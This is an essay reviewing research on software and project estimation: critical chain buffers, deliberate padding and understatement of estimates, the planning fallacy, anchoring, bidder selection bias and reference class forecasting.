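The developer would then have good reason to quote 38 days. Halving gives 19 days for the task, and the usual rule adds a buffer of 9.5, so the promise is 28.5 days. If the developer had quoted 19 days, the promise would have been 14.25. The manager thinks the 19 days are aggressive, but the plan now has two layers of safety. Lechler, Ronen and Stohr (2005) mention this danger in *Critical Chain*, an article that compares the method with critical path planning. They cite earlier reviewers who asked whether workers would double their estimates.

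Removing the penalty takes away a reason to pad, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to work quickly or estimate carefully. Critical chain relies on short durations and daily questions to provide that reason. Herroelen and Leus doubt that constant urgency is desirable, since people can't work under stress all the time.

The project still has a deadline, which APM describes as a hard commitment to the customer, so the penalty for lateness now falls mainly on the project manager. That gives the manager a reason to want a large buffer, while customers and senior managers may want a smaller one. APM expects some of them to object to a buffer that takes up a third of the schedule. They can find and cut a shared buffer more easily than padding hidden inside tasks. If they cut the 15 days in the example to five, the team will have 35 days for work that takes an average of 34.

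### What was already known before Goldratt

Wiest described the central concept of critical chain more than thirty years before the early writing on the method. In *Some Properties of Schedules for Large Projects with Limited Resources* (1964), he showed that the critical path loses its usual meaning when resources are limited, because a job may have to wait for people or equipment as well as for earlier jobs. He called the sequence that accounts for both constraints the "critical sequence". Herroelen and Leus report that much of the early writing on critical chain nevertheless presented it as the most important breakthrough in the history of project management.

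Trietsch finds earlier sources for most of the rest. A 1965 book on construction scheduling included a contingency that served as a project buffer. In 1981 Schonberger discussed how due dates for individual tasks let work expand. Portougal, writing in the Soviet Union in 1972, showed mathematically that multitasking delays projects, though he assumed certain durations and interchangeable resources. In a 1988 paper on when to order items for large projects, Trietsch and Boaz Ronen worked on something close to the feeding buffer.

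Trietsch thinks even the theory of constraints was not new to project managers. Critical path planners already looked for the sequence that limited the project, concentrated on it, fitted other work around it and then checked whether the limit had moved. Trietsch remembers learning this as a business student in the mid-1970s, before Goldratt formulated the theory for factories.

The hero of Goldratt's novel is a professor who can't find what he needs in project management textbooks and dismisses the research on scheduling shared resources as irrelevant. Trietsch thinks the character had a point about the textbooks. Many said that shared resources could lengthen a project but didn't clearly explain that planners can't identify the critical path until they have resolved conflicts over those resources. Trietsch credits Goldratt with combining ideas that others had offered separately, and compares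 him to the first person to attach an eraser to a pencil.

Lechler and colleagues see a larger difference. They argue that critical path planning protects individual tasks and usually deals with one project at a time, while critical chain protects the whole project and includes guidance on sharing scarce people among several projects. Ronen is one of the three, so he and his co-author on the 1988 paper later reached rather different conclusions about how much Goldratt had added.

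Trietsch's evidence on the individual ideas is hard to dispute, but the ideas depend on one another, so combining them is worth more than his comparison with the pencil suggests. If a manager halves the estimates but keeps the due dates, even more people will be punished for late tasks. Adding a project buffer without removing the safety from the tasks only lengthens the schedule.

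## Padding as a way to cope with pressure from customers and managers

Critical chain planners assume that the extra time in a task's estimate protects that task, so they remove it and pool it. Matsubara and colleagues found that software teams also pad estimates to make time for other work, such as fixing bugs in a feature they have already delivered. If a planner halved those estimates, the bugs would still need fixing, but the plan would no longer include time for that work.

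Most of their evidence comes from the Brazilian firm they observed, which writes software for large telecommunications companies. One researcher spent about 152 hours there in early 2020 and sat in on four estimation sessions and 40 daily meetings. Eight of the twelve interviewees worked there. Because padding is a sensitive subject, the researchers made no audio recordings, but they sent their notes to the interviewees to check.

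### How nine days became eight

In the teams the researcher observed, developers and a tester each estimated their own part of a task. The group then agreed on an internal estimate, which the team leader turned into a date for the customer. In one session, the estimates were five days for development, two for local tests and two for beta tests. Thinking aloud, the leader said, "I don't know whether I can defend nine days." The tester offered to do each round of tests in a day and a half, and the leader replied that eight days was defensible.

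Nobody had said the tests would be simpler than first thought. The original four days may have included slack, since the same leader complained of receiving many padded estimates. But if the work had an even chance of being done in nine days, and the same relative spread as the ten-day example task, promising eight days cut the chance of finishing on time to about 41 percent.

The leader used "defensible estimate" to mean one that a leader can justify to the customer. This leader accepted a high figure if the estimator could explain it by the complexity or novelty of the task, and checked the figure against a baseline from a senior developer and the team manager. An accurate estimate can fail this test, because an experienced developer may rightly expect trouble in part of the system without being able to say what it will be.

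### Who adds the time, and who knows about it

Developers add some of the padding themselves. One developer estimates three days for a task they expect to take one, and believes all developers quietly do something similar. This developer had been in trouble before for estimating too low, so the extra time may be an honest correction for optimism. A team leader, however, said that developers want to work without pressure and hardly ever estimate anything at one hour.

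Leaders then pad the estimates further. One leader adds a day or two to small tasks and up to five days to large ones, mainly because the team is inexperienced. The same leader adds extra for a developer who is known to be optimistic or whose work tends to come back from testing with errors. If a developer turned one day into three and this leader added two, the customer would get an estimate of five days for a task the developer expected to finish in one.

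Leaders often don't tell developers about the second addition. A developer who estimated five days has five days to finish, whatever date the customer was given. Some leaders worry that people will work more slowly if they know there is plenty of time, which is Parkinson's law again. But secrecy also gives developers a reason to build private reserves, because they are held to a figure with no reserve in it even though the team has one.

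When one leader quoted a round number, such as 10, 20 or 30 days, the customer always complained that it was too high, suspecting that the team had rounded it up. So the leader changed a developer's estimate of 15 days to 17, which looks more precise.

Teams sometimes can't pad a task because the work is urgent or the company's directors have already promised a date. A customer with a technical background won't accept extra days for changing the label on a field. The hardest cases are tasks that look simple from outside but touch difficult code, because the team needs the time and can't explain why. One leader said that tasks with high customer expectations can't be late either, and that they lead to overtime.

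### What the extra time is for

Matsubara and colleagues found that teams used padding for three purposes. The first was to keep a reserve against risk, for example when a task was poorly defined or depended on another company's software. The second was to gain time for other tasks. One leader had promised a feature in 30 working days and was counting on the padding in other tasks to complete it. The third was to improve quality. After one team delivered a feature without testing it, the testers found many bugs, and the leader added a day to some other tasks to make time to fix the bugs.

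Suppose a team has two tasks that each need ten days, and the customer insists on having the first in seven. The team delivers a basic version on day seven and quotes 13 days for the second task. It spends three of those days completing the first. The team finishes both tasks by day 20, as it would have with honest estimates, and keeps both promises.

This kind of padding can also shift costs to the customer. An analyst described a team that was contracted to deliver four features but delivered only three, then included time for the fourth in its estimate for a later project. If the price is based on the estimate, the customer pays for that feature twice unless the team reduced the first bill.

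Software engineers use *technical debt* to mean shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. Matsubara and colleagues argue that padding gives teams time to fix these shortcuts when nobody will openly give them that time, and that the profession should recognise padding as a legitimate tool. One manager at the firm agreed and asked the researchers to present their findings on padding to a new team leader as training.

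### How common the practice is

Magazinius, Börjesson and Feldt (2011) also found padding when they interviewed 15 people, mostly project and line managers, at six large companies in Sweden for *Investigating Intentional Distortions in Software Cost Estimation*. They asked each person how a recent project had reached its estimate and whose interests were involved, without mentioning distortion directly. Eleven interviewees described increases to estimates, all deliberate, and ten described deliberate decreases.

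| Reason for changing an estimate | Direction | Interviewees | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding other activities in the estimate | Up | 6 | 4 |
| Avoiding overspending | Up | 4 | 3 |
| Protecting or adding jobs | Up | 4 | 3 |
| Getting an unwanted feature dropped | Up | 3 | 3 |
| Taking resources for one's own project | Up | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure from management | Down | 7 | 4 |
| Selling an idea | Down | 6 | 3 |
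| Preparing for negotiations | Either | 6 | 6 |
| Personal agendas | Either | 4 | 2 |
| Agendas of a site, team or customer | Either | 3 | 3 |
| Copying the budget | Either | 3 | 3 |
| Ignoring uncertainty | Either | 3 | 3 |

The most common reason for increasing an estimate was to hide other activities, which matches what Matsubara and colleagues found. Project teams that thought their allowances were too low raised other estimates to gain time for testing or maintenance. But one interviewee's team had raised its estimates for fixing bugs to gain time for new development, so the hidden work doesn't always improve quality. Other increases had nothing to do with keeping promises to customers. Some line managers wanted more staff because a large group brought prestige, and some developers inflated estimates for features they thought unnecessary so that planners would drop them.

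The counts of people who mentioned each reason don't measure how often it affected an estimate. Seven of the 15 interviewees worked at one company, and most talked about other people's behaviour instead of their own. Interviewees said that estimates for small projects were easier to distort because managers examined them less closely.

For *Confirming Distortional Behaviors in Software Cost Estimation Practice*, Magazinius and Feldt asked 48 practitioners at eight companies how often estimates were distorted. On a scale where 1 meant never, 3 sometimes and 5 always, raising estimates to avoid overspending averaged 3.2, and managers ordering estimates that were too low averaged 3.0. Hiding smaller projects or features in larger estimates averaged 2.5, and using estimates to protect jobs averaged 1.7. Expecting the first estimate to match the final result scored highest, at 3.7, which suggests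 that people often treat early forecasts as promises.

The sample was small and uneven. Twenty-nine of the answers came from one contractor, where only about 17 percent of a mailing list replied. Magazinius and Feldt also interviewed three managers, whose accounts help explain the scores. One said that at their company, overspending could badly damage a manager's career while underspending was easier to forgive, and that managers spent any large surplus on unnecessary refinements. Another, at a contractor, thought experienced colleagues accepted low estimates to win projects because they could spread the extra costs over other projects. The third said deliberately raised estimates often turned out to be realistic, possibly because the original figures were too optimistic.

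Albert Lederer and Jayesh Prasad studied the same behaviour two decades earlier. *Information System Cost Estimating* (1990), which they wrote with four colleagues, draws on interviews at a chemical manufacturer with 17 information systems staff and four managers from departments that used the systems. It concluded that estimating there was partly rational and partly political. Lederer and Prasad then surveyed 116 project managers and analysts about padding and its opposite, which they called shrinking. According to a summary by Magazinius and colleagues, people who cared more about completing a project were more likely to pad, especially developers who estimated systems they would later build. People who wanted to complete more projects were more likely to shrink their estimates, since a low figure helps a project win approval.

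The survey also asked about 24 possible causes of inaccurate estimates. Lederer and Prasad found that some of the answers tended to go together, and named one such group "politics". This group included pressure from managers to raise or lower estimates, managers removing padding, and teams cutting a project's scope to stay within its estimate.

Lederer and Prasad (1993) reported that only one in four development projects finished within its estimate, and that estimates were more accurate in organisations that considered whether people met them when judging their performance. The second finding is hard to interpret, because such reviews may encourage people either to estimate more carefully or to pad their estimates and then use all the time.

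Many practitioners consider some of this lying. In a 2006 survey described in *Lying on Software Projects*, 86 percent of respondents had encountered lying, most often in estimates and progress reports. The figure covers low estimates as well as padded ones. Respondents said that developers were the most aware of the lying and often knew when their managers didn't. *The Role of Organisational Phenomena in Software Cost Estimation* (2018), a study based on 18 interviews about three projects, found that top managers may also cause distortions themselves.

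### What hidden padding does to records and technical debt

Matsubara and colleagues acknowledge that padding hides from customers how a team balances its commitments, and they call for more open ways to balance them. One problem with hiding this is that the team's records become wrong. In the example of the two ten-day tasks, the records will show seven days for the first and 13 for the second. If the customer later orders two more tasks like the first, a promise based on those records will allow 14 days for 20 days of work. The team will then have to cover the missing six days from other estimates, which will make the records of that work wrong too.

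AYE Conference's *The Liar's Contest*, an essay on bargaining over estimates, suggests that projects may keep poor records of past estimates because people enjoy the contest and don't want to face the consequences of losing it. A team could avoid part of the problem by keeping private records of how it actually spent its time, though the customer's records would still be wrong. Matsubara and colleagues similarly recommend that teams label padding by purpose. A lot of padding for unfinished tasks or quality work would show that the original estimates were too low, or that the team had failed to defend them. One leader already did this informally, by adding half a day to a one-day testing estimate and telling the team what it was for.

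Padding also conceals technical debt from the people whose deadlines help to cause it. In *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, Wiese (2026) argues that business managers see the time pressure and the later delays but not the debt that connects them. In Wiese's example, a developer expects a change to take two days, then finds that old shortcuts make it a two-week job. The customer receives the change a week late and doesn't know why. If the team had quietly covered the delay with padding from another task, the customer wouldn't have known about the delay at all, and would have had no reason to allow more time in future.

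Someone who pads could reply that the customer or manager would cut the quality work if they could see it. Some evidence supports this. Matsubara and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners said that customers may refuse time for repaying technical debt unless the customers benefit directly. Besker, Martini and Bosch found in *Technical Debt Triage in Backlog Management* that such repairs compete with customers' requests, and that teams often keep them on a "shadow backlog", a list separate from the official plan. Wiese notes that repairs on an official list tend to sink to the bottom, where eventually nobody reviews them. In the nine-day episode, the tester gave up a day of testing as soon as the leader expressed doubt.

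Wiese proposes several ways to protect visible repairs. A team under heavy pressure from customers can negotiate a fixed share of its time for repairs. It can set a date on which it must reconsider each repair, so that none is forgotten. It can also calculate when a repair will have saved as much time as it took. If a flaw wastes an hour of a developer's time about once a week, or 4.5 hours a month, and takes three eight-hour days to fix, the team recovers that time after 24 / 4.5 = 5.3 months. A manager can dispute these estimates, but they justify three days of work better than a vague request for cleaner code does.

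At least one team has managed technical debt openly for more than a few weeks. Wiese, Serwa and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Technical Debt Management*, worked for 16 months with a team that builds signal-processing systems. The team chose its own methods, and reminders such as a checkbox on each work item led to a lasting rise in its awareness of technical debt. But this was one team that had agreed to take part, and the researchers had earlier found that many companies' attempts were half-hearted and ended early. The case for hiding repairs is therefore strongest where a customer can veto individual pieces of work, and much weaker where the team or its own managers decide what to work on.

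### Itemising and defending an estimate

The leader who had doubted whether nine days was defensible also had a customer who tried to shorten every deadline. The leader began breaking each estimate into items, with a time for each, and going through them with the customer. Complicated tasks were split into smaller items. The leader said the customer was starting to accept the dates because little was left to dispute.

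Itemising works well for time that the task itself needs. If the estimate also includes three days for finishing a different feature, the leader can list them honestly only by naming that feature, and the customer may then refuse to pay for it. The leader therefore has to defend the quality work too, or give it up.

Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues (2022), in *The best defense is a good defense*, adapted three well-known negotiation methods into a set of cards, called lenses, to help estimators do this. Each lens has a principle and some questions to ask under pressure. With one, the estimator tries to find out why the other person wants an earlier date. With another, the estimator looks for a commitment that would satisfy both sides, such as delivering the most urgent part first. The estimator can then change what the team promises without changing the forecast.

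Five practitioners tried the lenses in a role-play in which one of them pressed the other four to accept a commitment their estimate didn't support. All four used the lenses for asserting an estimate and for proposing another commitment. Three didn't understand a card meant to guide them to the right lens. One of the least experienced participants disliked arguing with senior people and asked for ready-made sentences, which suggests knowing what to say may not be enough when the other person has more power.

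### Testing whether people can learn to defend estimates

In *Moving on from the software engineers' gambit*, Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the training with 32 practitioners, half of them in a control group. The trained group watched less than half an hour of interactive videos. Each video presented a situation in which someone was pressing for a lower estimate. Viewers chose a response, then received a score and an explanation of which responses amounted to giving in. The control group answered questions about pressure they had faced at work and its consequences.

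Before and after the training, both groups rated their intention to defend their estimates, their attitude to doing so, whether people important to them would approve, and whether they felt able to do it. Afterwards, they read five new scenarios and chose one of four responses to each, only one of which defended the estimate. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the table, a factor above 1 favours an improvement or an advantage from the training, and a factor below 1 favours neither.

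| Measure | Trained group, after compared with before | Trained group compared with controls, after |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to defend | Bayes factor 5.3 (p = 0.008) | Bayes factor 0.20 (p = 0.86) |
| Approval from others | Bayes factor 5.3 (p = 0.027) | Bayes factor 0.16 (p = 0.96) |
| Attitude | Bayes factor 1.4 (p = 0.047) | Bayes factor 0.30 (p = 0.56) |
| Feeling able to defend | Bayes factor 1.4 (p = 0.109) | Bayes factor 0.33 (p = 0.54) |
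| Defensive choices in five scenarios | Not measured before | Median 4 against 3; Bayes factor 1.2 (p = 0.052) |

The trained group's intentions rose but didn't end up higher than the controls'. The data were about five times more likely if the training gave no advantage on intentions than if it did. Matsubara and colleagues still conclude, from the before-and-after rise and the scenario choices, that the training makes people more likely to defend their estimates.

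They point out that the controls had probably been more willing to defend their estimates from the start. Comparing final scores could therefore hide a real effect. The controls' intentions showed no clear rise. Comparing how much each group changed would have been a better test, but with 16 people in each group, the results would still need caution, because unusually low scores tend to move towards the average when people answer the same questions again.

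The scenario result is weaker than the medians suggest. The data were only 1.2 times as likely if the training helped as if it didn't, which is close to no evidence. The trained group had just practised on similar questions and learned which answers the researchers preferred, so some may have recognised the right answer without being more willing to give it to a customer. Thirteen of the 45 participants dropped out, and they had more experience on average than those who stayed. The results are therefore weaker evidence about senior staff, who may do much of the negotiating.

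All 16 people in the trained group said the principles could be useful in their work. The training takes little time, so a company would lose little by trying it. But the experiment doesn't show that people would stick to an estimate when a real customer objected. It also didn't measure whether people who learn to defend an honest estimate pad less.

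## The opposing view: most estimates are too low

Training people to defend their estimates is of little use if the estimates are too low. Some researchers think they usually are, and that managers should worry about optimism before they worry about padding. Most software projects overrun even though some of their estimates contain padding, so people's private forecasts are probably lower still. Suppose developers add 15 percent to what they privately expect, and the work takes 30 percent longer than the figure they submit. The work then takes 1.15 × 1.30 = 1.495 times as long as they expected. If a manager removes the padding, the overrun will grow from 30 percent to about 50 percent, unless people were wasting the extra time.

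### How often projects overrun

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, conclude from ten surveys that 60 to 80 percent of software projects exceed their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun is probably 30 to 40 percent. A later article republished by InfoQ puts the average at about 30 percent and finds little change since the 1980s.

A much higher figure, 89 percent, comes from a 1994 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. Moløkken and Jørgensen distrust it because Standish refused to explain how it chose its projects. Its questionnaire also seems to have made people record under-budget projects as having "less than 20% overrun". But none of the other surveys used a random sample, and managers may have understated their own overruns.

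In the oldest of the surveys, which covered 72 projects, 65 percent finished late and only 4 percent finished early. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that most estimates contain plenty of spare time. The other 31 percent finished on time, which is surprisingly high because work rarely takes exactly as long as forecast. Some teams probably stretched or trimmed the work to fit the date, though managers may also have counted near misses as on time.

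Larger datasets are available on cost. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied 5,392 IT projects and found that extreme overruns were far more common than a bell curve would predict. They suggest that a fault in one component can cause faults in others that depend on it. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the inflation-adjusted final costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types with their budgets at approval. The table shows seven of the types.

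| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | More than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, or 51 percent, went over budget. The averages are high because a minority of projects went far over. If the 82 percent of IT projects that avoided a large overrun had averaged no overrun, the other 18 percent would have had to average 400 percent to produce the figure in the table.

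An honest median estimate would also be too low half the time and produce a positive average overrun. On the example task, with a median of ten days and a mean of 11.3, the average overrun would be 13 percent, close to the figure for roads. So while the data show that some kinds of project have budgets that are far too low, and that modest padding would protect little against the worst cases, they don't show that most budgets are too low.

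The Olympic Games are the clearest example. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) lists 22 Games held between 1968 and 2022, all of which went over budget, by 2 to 720 percent. If each budget had a 50 percent chance of being enough, the chance of all 22 falling short would be about one in four million.

### The planning fallacy

The 1976 Montreal Olympics went 720 percent over budget, though the city's mayor had said that the Games could "no more have a deficit than a man can have a baby". Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) use the story in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* to introduce a more ordinary habit. People often believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979.

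Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between singular information, which is about the task itself, such as its steps and likely difficulties, and distributional information, which is about how long similar tasks have taken. A forecaster who imagines the steps and adds up their durations is taking an inside view, and will tend to leave out interruptions that nobody can foresee individually. An outside view includes those interruptions because it starts from how long the last ten such jobs took.

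Buehler and colleagues tested this on students, who predicted when they would finish various pieces of work.

| Work | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| Computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
| Computer assignment, after linking it to past work | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% |

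The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date. The figures for time taken leave out students who had not finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the real delays were longer.

The students might have given early dates to make a good impression, so the researchers told some of those predicting school and personal tasks that the study would compare their predictions with the results. These students were just as optimistic as the others. On average, students were 74 percent sure they would finish their school assignments by the time they predicted, about twice the share who did.

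In another experiment, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for the work, 3 percent were about possible problems and 7 percent were about past experience. When students explained why they had missed an earlier prediction, they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that occasion, so they had little reason to expect it again. Students who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past record, and they overestimated how long the work would take instead of underestimating it.

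*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* instead attributes low estimates to the pleasure people take in expecting a task to be easy, which can outweigh the harm of planning badly. The model predicts that paying for accuracy will make forecasts more realistic, while paying for speed will make them more optimistic.

These students had little reason to pad, because nobody was going to punish them for missing a prediction. The results are good evidence of what people privately believe, but they can't show how much an employee would add before giving the figure to a manager. The students were also predicting a finishing date, whereas a developer may be estimating hours of effort. The computer assignment took about an hour, yet students with a one-week deadline finished it after 4.3 days on average and those with a two-week deadline after 9.1. Most of the error was in predicting when they would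 get round to it.

Professionals also misjudge their own working time, sometimes even after finishing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 experienced developers through 246 real tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers still had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

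The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026), the organisation that ran the trial, repeated it with newer tools and found that tasks took 18 percent less time for returning developers and 4 percent less for new ones, although neither result ruled out zero effect. The true savings were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median worker reported a threefold gain in speed, but METR warned that such reports may well be too high.

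### Anchoring on the client's expectation

A client who mentions a low figure can pull an estimate down even if the estimator tries to ignore it. Psychologists call this anchoring. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment in which software professionals estimated the same system. Those who heard nothing about the customer's expectations gave an average of 456 hours. Those told that the customer thought 1,000 hours reasonable averaged 555, and those told 50 hours averaged 99. Both groups given a figure were also told that the customer knew very little about the work and that they should disregard the figure. Most participants said it hadn't affected them at all.

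Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad tested whether this happens outside the laboratory by paying 46 software companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, to estimate five projects. The companies knew they wouldn't be invited to build the systems, so they had no reason to quote low to win the work. For each project, the researchers randomly gave some companies the original specification and others a version with misleading information.

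One altered specification included a preliminary budget worth about 100 hours of work, with a note that the client had set it without knowing what the system would cost. The median estimate was 724 hours, compared with 956 for the original version. Another specification gave the developers only three weeks to finish. If a tight schedule changes the total effort, it should increase it, because people working in a hurry have to coordinate more. But the median estimate fell from 214 hours to 142.

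Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) found in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* that only the short schedule had a large and statistically significant effect. The client's low budget reduced the median estimate by about 24 percent, much less than the 78 percent reduction from the 50-hour anchor in the laboratory. The companies had more time and relevant experience, which may have protected them. In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, the same researchers report that totally irrelevant information had much less effect in the field, but that information relevant to the work could still mislead estimators badly. A three-week schedule is harder to ignore because the team needs to know about it.

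Jørgensen recommends that someone other than the estimator first remove such information from the specification. If the estimate is then too high for the client's budget, the team should reduce what it will deliver rather than lower the estimate. Removing the information is possible when a client sends a document, but much harder when the estimator has already heard the date in a meeting.

### The lowest of several honest bids

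The same 46 companies estimated that the largest of the five projects would take anywhere from 240 to 3,371 hours. A client who chose the lowest estimate would very likely have seen an overrun, even if the estimates were right on average.

Suppose a job will take 100 days whoever does it, and five firms bid 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 days. The bids average 100 days, so the firms as a group are neither optimistic nor padding. The client picks the lowest bid, and the job overruns by 20 days, or 25 percent of the bid. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning firm tends to be the one that underestimated the work most.

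More bidders make the problem worse. The next table shows the effect when the firms' estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on 100 days, with a standard deviation of 20 days.

| Number of bidders | Average lowest bid (days) | Expected overrun (days) | Overrun as a share of that bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 13% |
| 5 | 76.7 | 23.3 | 30% |
| 10 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 44% |

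Padding reduces the overrun but may not remove it. If all five firms add 15 percent to their honest estimates, the lowest bid averages 88.3 days and the client still sees a 13 percent overrun. The firms would each need to add about 30 percent for the winning bid to match the actual time on average. A client who saw only the winning bid and the result would conclude that software firms are optimistic, even though all five had padded.

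Jørgensen has tested this with real bids. In *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, he describes a study in which 35 firms bid for the same project and the researchers hired four of them to build it. The three firms chosen partly or mainly on price overran by 130 to 174 percent. The fourth, chosen mainly for its competence, overran by 15 percent, but its price was more than seven times the lowest of the four. Firms with relevant experience had bid 60 percent more on average than firms without it, so the low bidders may have understood the work less well. Four firms are too few to separate this from bad luck in estimating. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) combined a statistical model with an experiment and concluded that selection could account for much of the overrun in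 software projects. He also found that few software firms were aware of this effect.

Selection can make estimates too low even without bidding. In *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) simulated cost and benefit forecasts for 461 proposed Swedish transport projects. The forecasts were right on average but contained random errors. They then chose the 100 projects that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects cost about 15 percent more than predicted. At 50 percent, the overrun was about 30 percent. A manager who approves the features with the best ratio of value to estimated effort will see the same pattern, because a feature is more likely to be approved if its effort has been underestimated.

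Selection can't explain Buehler and colleagues' results, however, since the students would have written their theses whatever date they predicted.

### Understating the cost to win approval

Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has long argued that many low forecasts are deliberate. A promoter who gives the honest cost of a railway may lose funding to a rival who understates it. In his view, honest mistakes would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, so a persistent bias needs another explanation. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) distinguishes strategic misrepresentation, where forecasters know the figure is too low, from optimism bias, where they believe it, though both can affect the same project.

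Eliasson and Fosgerau wrote their article partly to rebut this argument. Their simulation shows that honest errors can produce a persistent bias among the projects that go ahead, so the bias alone doesn't prove that anyone lied, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out lying either. The Swedish interviews by Magazinius and colleagues provide more direct evidence of understatement, since six of the 15 people described lowering an estimate to sell an idea. Neither the interviews nor the overrun figures can show how much of the average overrun comes from deliberate understatement.

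What a manager should do about low estimates depends on whether they come from honest optimism or from a need for a low figure. Optimists may welcome better data, but promoters who need a low figure will look for a way round it. Deliberate understatement can also coexist with padding. Someone who understates a project's cost to win it and then pads the estimate for each task is responding sensibly to two different incentives, and the project's final overrun will reflect both.

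### Whether overruns rule out padding

An overrun doesn't show that the original estimate contained no padding. The five tasks below would all have the same record, with 10 days approved and 12 taken.

| What happened | Private forecast | Submitted | Approved | Work needed | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate, but too low | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Padding, but even more optimism | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
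| Padding, then a start four days late | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Padding, but nobody remembered four days of testing | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Padding, then a cut by the manager | 12 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Each case calls for a different response. More time would help where the estimate was honest but might be wasted on the person who started late. The manager who made the cut should stop cutting, and the team that forgot testing needs a checklist more than a buffer.

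To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need people's private forecasts, recorded before they submit a figure and hidden from their manager. The researcher would also need the submitted and approved figures, the start date, the hours worked and a list of tasks missing from the plan. A private forecast higher than the submitted one would show deliberate understatement, and a lower one would show padding. Both forecasts would have to answer the same question, because a private P50 and a submitted P80 can differ without any dishonesty.

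In the Norwegian organisation that Grimstad and colleagues studied, projects whose estimators had added a buffer came in under the estimate on average, but would have overrun without it. If that is typical, padding and optimism are both common and partly cancel out, and removing only the padding would make estimates worse. But the researchers studied just one organisation, and they asked about buffers openly and afterwards, so estimators could have hidden larger margins.

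### Forecasting from finished projects

Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Improving the accuracy of project schedules*, note that giving planners more detail about a project has, on its own, had a limited effect on their optimism. More detail may only make the inside view more vivid. Reference class forecasting starts instead from the recorded results of similar projects.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides the method into five steps. The planner chooses a class of past projects, which should be similar to the new one but numerous enough to compare, and sets out how they ended, including the extremes. The planner then makes an intuitive estimate of the new project, judges how well such estimates have predicted results before, and moves the estimate towards the class average. The less reliable the intuitive estimates have been, the further the planner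 should move it. If r measures reliability, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect, a simple version is:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

If similar projects took 150 days on average and the planner estimates 100, the corrected estimate is 150 − 0.6 × 50 = 120 days when the planner's estimate has a reliability of 0.6. With a reliability of 0.2, it is 140 days. The hardest part is usually finding enough past projects with trustworthy records.

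Another version uses the ratio of actual to estimated time. Suppose a firm has finished ten similar projects, with ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.9. Five took at most 1.2 times their estimate, and eight took at most 1.6 times. If the team estimates a new project at 100 days, the firm can use 120 days as a rough P50 and 160 as a rough P80. The additions of 20 and 60 percent are called uplifts. A real reference class should be much larger, because with only ten projects, a single one can move the P80 by several weeks.

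The British government applies uplifts of this kind to the cost of public projects. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the Treasury's guidance of 2003 and the Department for Transport's guidance of 2006 based their "optimism bias uplifts" on reference class forecasts. The size of an uplift depends on how certain the government wants to be that the money will be enough. Planners may argue for a smaller one if their team is unusually capable, but the report says they need objective evidence, since almost every team believes this about itself. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) similarly warns that adjusting the forecast for a particular project can bring the original bias back.

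New kinds of project may have no obvious reference class. For example, nobody has records of finished commercial fusion power plants, so planners have to use data from other large projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) notes that the risks of those projects may not apply to fusion, but describes this approach as the only practical way to base the correction on evidence.

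The method can also correct for padding. If a team's projects usually finish in 80 percent of the estimated time, the ratio will be 0.8 and the forecast will come down. This works only if teams record their times honestly, because a team that hides early finishes will have a ratio close to one however much it pads.

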